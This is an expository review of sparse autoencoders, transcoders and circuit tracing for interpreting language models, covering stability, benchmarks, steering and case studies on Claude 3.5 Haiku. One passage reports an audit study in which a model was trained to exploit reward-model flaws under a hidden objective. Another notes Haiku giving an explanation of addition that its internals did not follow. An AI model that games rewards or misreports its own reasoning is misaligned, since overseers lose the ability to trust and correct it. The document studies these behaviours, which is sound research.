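An SAE starts training with random weights, which are set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize the total overlap between their directions, and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions overlapped by at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

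The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a single training run misses features that a person would recognise. SAEs with the original ReLU design had more latents in common than those with the newer TopK design.

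Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the disagreement is less damaging than these percentages suggest. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words. Even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for their lower activity, removing the unstable ones affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

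The unstable directions differed individually from run to run, but as a group they covered nearly the same part of the activation space each time. Different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and SAEs seem to do something similar when the data don't favour one choice. An SAE is therefore one of several usable ways to divide up a model's activations, and it can't serve as an inventory of everything the model represents.

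### Random networks and random directions

Another concern is that an SAE's latents may look meaningful regardless of what the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues had found that latents from a one-layer transformer with shuffled weights were much less interesting than those from the trained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. These descriptions often predicted where a latent would be active about as well as descriptions of latents from the trained models did. When the team instead gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the predictions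 fell to near chance.

This may be because any given word is rare in text, and even a random network passes on some information about which word it has just processed. But in the random models, most latents at every depth responded to one or a few particular tokens, while in the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. The experiment is evidence against relying on the scores, but only weak evidence that latents from trained models are meaningless.

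In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In a looser version, each direction could move but had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting value. On Gemma 2 2B, the looser version scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. It also matched the ordinary SAE on a fact-editing test, in which researchers change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives the same language for the city.

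This comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02, so a limit of 0.8 leaves room for a lot of learning. SAEs with fully fixed directions did clearly worse than an ordinary SAE, explaining 58% of the variance in the activations rather than 85% and scoring about 0.6 rather than 0.73 on editing. But they did just as well on a test of whether a single latent can identify a concept such as a profession or a language. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will often fit by chance.

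The team also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to check which ones SAEs recover. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

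### Benchmarks

Most new SAE designs had aimed to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran eight kinds of test on more than 200 SAEs to see whether this made them more useful. Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow latents together, reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best designs but were better at separating concepts. Absorption worsened with dictionary size in all designs, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

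Some of the tests were unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on two of them could fall as an SAE trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Both tests remove a set of latents and measure the effect on a probe, and results on both had favoured Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin also trained four similar SAEs from three random seeds each, and on many of the tests each seed produced a different winner. The absorption results do not depend on the two faulty tests, but small differences between designs on this benchmark are weak evidence that one design is better.

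### Detecting known concepts

The most reliable test in Chanin's audit came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which used 113 classification datasets to compare probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained directly on a model's activations. The researchers expected latents to help most under difficult conditions, such as few examples, wrong labels or new kinds of text. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but when a selection procedure chose the best probe for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the options did not consistently improve results.

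Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a safety task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and testing them on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and new kinds of prompt. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data, and one on about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. The team cited this as one reason for giving basic SAE research lower priority.

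Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection on a much wider range of concepts. They took 500 descriptions of SAE latents for each of four layers in Gemma 2 models and had GPT-4o-mini write texts with and without each concept. The difference between the average activations on the two sets of texts, a method the Sonnet team had tried for steering, was one of the simplest detectors and one of the best. SAEs were not competitive, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels.

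The shortcomings described above may partly explain this. An ordinary probe can use everything in an activation, including what the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it isn't affected by the gaps that absorption leaves. The evidence strongly favours ordinary probes when researchers know which concept they are looking for and have labelled examples. Defenders of SAEs largely accept this, but argue that detecting known concepts was never the best use of SAEs.

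### Steering and the choice of latent

AxBench also tested how well each method could steer a model to include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one made the score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning, which trains the model further on examples. SAEs did worse than both, and worse than adding the difference between the model's average activations on text with and without the concept.

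Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that SAEs had steered poorly on AxBench largely because of how the latents were chosen. AxBench had relied on labels written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by subject. They kept only the best matches among latents likely to affect the output, and chose a steering strength for each one. SAEs then came close to the score that AxBench had reported for LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes less compute than full finetuning, but they remained behind prompting.

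This shows that SAEs contain better steering directions than AxBench had found. But the comparison with finetuning involved different concepts, and the selection excluded concepts that no latent matched well. The procedure also needs labelled text, which removes one of the main advantages of an SAE over simpler ways of finding a direction.

Even a correct label may not reveal what a latent does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two latents that were both active on the word "green". These came from a transcoder, but the same problem can arise with an SAE. Suppressing the first latent changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The researchers then looked at which later latents each one tends to influence, and found that the second mostly fed into latents for colour codes such as "#6dbe5b".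 When they asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

They turned this into a test with ten groups of three to five similar latents, where only one latent in each group would steer the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and its rankings were scored on a scale where 0 means the right latent always came first and random guessing averages 0.5. It scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it saw only the texts that activate each latent most. With information about the later latents and the words each candidate promotes, it scored 0.355. The test was small, but it suggests that the usual way of labelling latents is a poor guide to their effects.

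### Discovering unknown concepts

The strongest case for SAEs remains the discovery of properties that nobody was looking for. Benchmarks built from known concepts don't measure this advantage.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a Claude model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. One flaw was a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. SAEs can therefore help auditors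 find a hidden objective, but the successful teams had several tools, so the exercise doesn't show how well they would have done without SAEs.

Auditors can also have too many latents to read. If 50 latents are active on each token, a 1,000-token answer produces 50,000 activations, many of them about punctuation or grammar. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this number by averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. The same answer then has only 50 active latents.

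In one example, a user asked Qwen 2.5 7B for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while those in the turn-averaged SAE included one for wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the turn-averaged latents as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using those latents, compared with 95% using ordinary latents, which often reveal particular words.

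## How circuit tracing builds a graph of a model's computation

To explain how Claude 3 Sonnet got from Kobe Bryant to Sacramento, researchers need to know which latents were active and how they were connected. MLP layers make these connections hard to measure because an SAE latent typically involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Suppose an earlier latent adds 2 to a neuron's weighted sum, and the neuron's output feeds a later latent. If the rest of the input contributes 1, the neuron's activation rises from 1 to 3. If the rest contributes −1, the activation rises only from 0 to 1. If the rest contributes −5, the activation stays at zero and the earlier latent has no effect. The strength of the connection therefore depends on the rest of the prompt.

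### From SAE latents to transcoders

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) measured the connections on particular inputs. They used gradients to estimate how much each SAE latent affected the output and later latents, much as attribution patching does for attention heads, and kept only the important ones. They also used these circuits to improve a classifier that might otherwise rely partly on gender to identify people's professions. In their procedure, SHIFT, a person looks through the latents the classifier uses and ablates those irrelevant to the task. This made the classifier work better on new data. They also built thousands of circuits automatically, for behaviours that another procedure had found. But these circuits do not give a general rule for how one latent affects another through an MLP layer.

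Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got round the problem by replacing the MLP layer. A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it learns to predict the layer's output from its input:

loss = ‖TC(x) − MLP(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where x is the MLP layer's input, TC(x) is the transcoder's output and zᵢ is the activation of latent i. Each latent reads from the residual stream before the layer and writes to the stream after it, so a researcher no longer has to trace anything through the original neurons. The direct contribution of latent i to a latent j in a later layer, at the same token position, is

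contribution = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes and eⱼ holds the input weights of latent j. The first factor depends on the prompt, and the second is the same for every prompt. It is a virtual weight, like the one between two neurons in different layers.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined transcoders with SAEs to study three behaviours of GPT-2 small, including the IOI task. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found transcoder latents significantly more interpretable than those of SAEs trained on the same model and data.

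### Crosscoders and repeated latents

Separate dictionaries for each layer make circuits look more complicated than they are, because a feature can stay in the residual stream for many layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features combine to form a third over several layers. SAEs at each layer would need 13 latents to describe these three features, and most of the latents would be copies.

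A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers at once:

f = ReLU(sum over layers ℓ of W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) + b)

The crosscoder then rebuilds each layer's activation from the same latent activations f, using separate decoder weights for each layer. A single latent can therefore represent a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer, and such features turned out to be common. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used crosscoders to follow features across snapshots of a model in training.

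Lindsey and colleagues noted that using crosscoders to describe circuits risks leaving out steps that the model performs. For example, if a model repeatedly strengthens a feature over ten layers, a crosscoder might simplify the description by representing the whole process as one latent.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined the two ideas in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

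a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the activations of that layer's latents, and ŷ(ℓ) is the prediction of the MLP layer's true output, y(ℓ). The team trained the latents of all layers together:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖W_dec,i‖ aᵢ)

The first sum runs over the layers and the second over all the latents. ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the single vector formed by concatenating latent i's decoder vectors, and the researchers choose the constants λ and c. The tanh function levels off at 1. Raising the value inside it from 0 to 2 increases its output by 0.96, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only another 0.04, so the penalty mostly reduces the number of active latents and does little to shrink strong activations.

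The team trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest CLT for the small model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The researchers estimated that training a CLT with 5 million latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

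### The replacement model and its local version

Substituting the CLT for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which still uses the original attention layers. For the small model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. CLTs did better than transcoders trained separately for each layer, but errors from early layers still accumulated in later ones.

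A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original's answers. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which *Circuit Tracing* defines by three steps:

1. Replace the MLP layers with the CLT.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix every attention pattern and every number that normalisation divides by at its value from that run.
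3. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction.

The local model has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. The researchers compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, such as a tangent line, which touches a curve at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

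The second step makes the connections between latents linear by fixing where the heads attend and how much normalisation scales the residual stream. Normally, doubling a latent's activation could change both. Once they are fixed, each head multiplies what it copies by a constant fraction and a constant matrix, and normalisation divides by a constant, so doubling a latent's activation exactly doubles its direct contribution to the input of every later latent. The only remaining nonlinearity is each latent's own JumpReLU.

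### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model produces a particular next token. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the small model completes with "DAG".

The graph has four types of node. Input nodes represent the prompt's tokens, and intermediate nodes represent active latents, each at a particular token position. Output nodes represent the most likely next tokens, up to ten. Error nodes represent the error terms, which affect later nodes but have no inputs because the CLT doesn't show where they came from.

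The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation. The weight w(s→t) adds up every path from the source's decoder vectors to the target's input weights, through the residual stream and the attention heads but not through other latents.

Suppose a latent for "digital" has an activation of 4 at the token "Digital", and its decoder vector is (0.5, 0.2). At the end of the prompt, a head gives 50% of its attention to "Digital" and copies the vector unchanged. A latent there that promotes words starting with D has the input weights (0.6, 1). If this is the only path, then

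w = 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.25

and the edge is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The target might also receive these other inputs:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for "digital" | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Latent for the start of an acronym | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Latent for ordinary prose | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.5 |
| Total input to the target | | | 2.5 |

The "digital" latent contributes 1.0 of the total 2.5, or 40%. JumpReLU leaves values above the threshold unchanged, so if the target's threshold is below 2.5, its activation is also 2.5.

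In the published graph for the acronym, one latent promotes tokens that continue with "DA". Its two largest inputs come from a latent for "digital" (0.098) and one in a group for "Analytics" (0.083). The third largest is an error term (0.071), so part of the explanation is missing even in an example the researchers chose to illustrate the method.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. To measure this influence, they ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the inputs to each node to add up to 1. In the table above, the sizes of the edges add up to 2.9, so the edge from "digital" becomes 1 ÷ 2.9 = 0.34. If the target supplies 0.2 of the input to the output "DAG", the path from "digital" through the target to "DAG" has a strength of 0.34 × 0.2 = 0.07.

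A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If the matrix A holds the rescaled edges, A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. A standard formula gives the whole sum at once:

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For another acronym prompt, the threshold for nodes had the following effect:

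| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from latents or tokens. The rest comes from error nodes, which here include everything the algorithm has removed.

### Grouping latents into supernodes

Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. Three latents were active on "Digital" in the acronym prompt, each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers combined the three into one supernode.

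Researchers group latents partly to work around feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. A researcher who wants to describe a general step such as "say 'during'" must therefore combine several narrower latents.

The researchers group latents into supernodes by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked in every case. Supernodes make a graph much easier to read, but the choice of groups is subjective, and none of the team's scores measures how good the grouping is.

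### Completeness and replacement scores

The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score. It measures the share of paths to the output, weighted by strength, that begin at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Suppose a token activates one latent, which activates another, which promotes the answer, and an error node supplies 20% of the input at each of the three steps. The completeness score is 0.8, because every node gets 80% of its input from a known source. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because it counts only the input that traces back to the token through all three steps.

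CLTs improve the replacement score by shortening the paths. On one prompt, the CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT reduced this path to latents in the first layer. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other over several layers, which the CLT's graph doesn't show. If the original model does the same, the CLT's explanation is simpler but less faithful. You couldn't tell this from either score, since both measure only how much of the graph comes from error nodes.

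### Testing a graph on the original model

Researchers test whether the original model uses a mechanism in the graph by changing a group of latents and checking whether the effects match the graph's predictions. To suppress a group, they typically set each latent's activation to the negative of its original value. They then change the original model's MLP outputs by the corresponding amount and run the rest of the model, keeping the attention patterns fixed. In the acronym example, suppressing the latents for "Digital" or for "Analytics" reduced the activity of the group that promotes "DA".

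Researchers can also swap one group of latents for another. If a graph suggests that a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas, they can suppress the Texas latents, activate California ones and check whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento.

A CLT latent writes to many layers, which complicates these tests. In the original model, a change in layer 2 may itself cause the change in layer 3, so adding the latent's contribution to both could count the same effect twice. The researchers avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and holding them fixed, so that only the layers after this range can respond.

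The test is easier to pass than it may seem, because with attention fixed, a latent's direct effect on the next one almost has to match the graph. Both come from the same linear calculation. The test is informative about whether the effect continues to later latents and the output. The researchers also chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and setting latents to zero was often too weak to change the answer.

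In a broader test, the team ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When the team made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The two models diverged more with each layer after that, so a graph is more reliable for effects in the next few layers than for distant ones.

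### Connections that hold across prompts

Each graph covers one prompt. The virtual weights between latents are the same for all prompts, so in principle they could describe the model's computation in general, but many of the largest ones connect latents that are never active together. For example, a latent that promotes the names of games had some of its strongest connections with latents for car design and peptides.

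*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They are a side effect of superposition. Ameisen and colleagues reduced the interference by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly its two latents are active together. The top connections for a latent for games then included billiards, sudoku and ultimate frisbee. But this method can miss inhibition, because a latent that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as it.

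### Explaining where attention heads attend

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the original graph shows that Haiku copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not why it attended there, even though selecting where to attend is the main part of what an induction head does.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained such choices by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of latents. If SAEs describe the residual stream at the current position and at an earlier one as sums of latents, the score becomes

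score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ · W_QK vⱼ) + bias and error terms

where aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a latent at the current position, bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a latent at the earlier one, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices.

The researchers also needed to know which attention heads carried each edge. If every layer has ten heads, information can cross five layers by 11⁵ routes (about 161,000), because in each layer it can pass through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream. The team therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But this makes connections through the MLP layers nonlinear again, a problem that transcoders had solved.

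In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied "Sally" attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team removed the aunt-or-uncle latents from these heads' keys, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

The method also revealed an unexpected way that Haiku checked whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended more strongly when the colour fitted the object, and others when it didn't. Haiku did not seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

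These calculations explain a head's score for one position, but attention also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Researchers still have to look for the important ones by hand.

### Replacing MLP layers with sparse transforms

Transcoders can break a general rule into many special cases. For addition, Haiku's CLT had separate latents for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed an alternative called a MOLT:

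f(x) = sum over t of φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × UₜVₜx

The first factor, in which φ is the nonlinearity, determines whether transform t is active and how strongly. The matrix UₜVₜ then produces a vector that depends on the input, whereas a transcoder latent would add a fixed vector. One transform might therefore map many countries to their capitals, while a transcoder could need a latent for each country.

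On a middle layer of Haiku, even the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the MLP output better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, at the same level of sparsity. On the 18-layer model, MOLTs also responded to small changes in the input more like the original layer. Oldfield, Im and colleagues independently developed a similar design in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025). The drawback of MOLTs is that researchers have to work out what each matrix does as well as when it is active. Some matrices had a clear function, but others seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that turned a "France" latent into a "Paris" one.

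### Open tools and query-key transcoders

In 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that generates attribution graphs for models with public weights. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes training its own CLTs on GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia now also offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B in which sparse units replace both the MLP and the attention layers. For each attention unit, the site lists the pairs of latents that explain where the unit attends.

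Other researchers have trained transcoders to reproduce attention patterns directly. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong from November 2026, describes an attempt to replace all of GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder. One kind replaces the MLP layers, another replaces the calculation of what heads copy, and the third replaces the calculation of where they attend. The third has separate sets of latents for queries and keys, and rebuilds each head's scores from them:

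q̂ = b_Q + Σ aᵢ uᵢ

k̂ = b_K + Σ aⱼ uⱼ

score = q̂ · k̂ ÷ 8

Here aᵢ is the activation of a query latent at the current position, aⱼ is the activation of a key latent at the earlier position, and the u vectors are what each latent contributes to that head. The division by 8 comes from GPT-2's attention formula. The heads in a layer share latents, but each head has its own u vectors, so one latent can affect where several heads attend. About 10 to 20 latents are active per token, with more in later layers.

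## What circuit tracing found and what it misses

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the CLT with 30 million latents. They labelled and grouped the latents in each graph before running any interventions, so the results could not influence the labels. Four of their case studies show what the method can find.

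### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital groups then both promoted "Austin". In the other route, Dallas connected directly to Austin.

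When the team suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, but the latents that promote capitals barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents that promote capitals, Haiku's answer was no longer a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which latents represented California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step route, because neither state appears in the prompt. Similar swaps worked for places other than US states, but some needed stronger interventions.

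### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The team asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model predicts one token at a time, and the team initially guessed that it would choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break before the second line. Latents for the sound of "grab it" activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit" at that line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" latents also appeared in the graph for the word "like", where they promoted latents that are active before comparisons.

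To test this, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and activated one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" alone also changed the middle of the line, so that it led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the latents for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

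The interventions show that Haiku can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but it is less clear how often it does so. The team found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the CLT lacked the right latents or because Haiku had not planned.

### Adding 36 and 59

For "calc: 36+59=", the graph had several parallel paths. One used latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate the sum as near 92. Another computed the last digit, using a latent that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together, they gave 95.

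Ameisen and colleagues call latents like the one for 6 and 9 lookup table latents, and explain why the model needs such a step. A latent applies its nonlinearity to a weighted sum, which is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. The weighted sums for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a latent is active for both of the first two problems, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, so no latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

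Suppressing the latents for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Adding the remaining digit, 9, to itself would explain that answer, but the same explanation doesn't account for why suppressing the latents for a final 9 gave 91 rather than 92.

When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the sum in this conversation contained the same kinds of latents as before and showed no sign of that method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

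The lookup latents also work outside arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, the latent for 6 and 9 helped Haiku predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, since the volume number plus 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced it with the latent for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

### Refusing to answer by default

When the team asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku did not recognize the name and declined to answer. The graph suggested that refusal is the default. Latents that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant turned on a group of "can't answer" latents. When the question was about Michael Jordan, latents for familiar people and known answers suppressed this group, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

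Activating the "known answer" latents in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it express uncertainty. But activating the latents for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the latents' normal activity. The team concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

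This part may still explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" latents were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognised his name. Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer.

### Coverage and labour

The four examples were chosen from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

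An experienced researcher could sometimes spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and usually had an overall picture after one to two hours, but interventions took longer. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, puts the total at a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of tens of words. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers.

### What a graph leaves out

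Fixing the attention patterns can remove the most important step from a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that is active on tokens following "(b)", as if Haiku had just copied a letter. It did not show how Haiku picked out 1945 as correct. The team then found three latents that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that they affect the answer. Attention heads probably use these latents to find the right letter, but the team could only guess at the details. Kamath and colleagues later developed their attention method to fill this gap.

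Error nodes can hide the start of a circuit. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused. Latents related to refusal were active, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated those latents. The CLT had probably seen little such text in training.

Graphs also omit inactive latents by default. Haiku answers the question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" latents are off, but a graph of that answer alone would show only how Haiku arrived at basketball. The researchers found the suppression by comparing the Jordan prompt with the Batkin one. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know which of the tens of millions of inactive latents to check.

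### One prompt at a time

Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" in a joint report by five organisations. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

Graphs of different prompts can also make one mechanism look like several. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 latents in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

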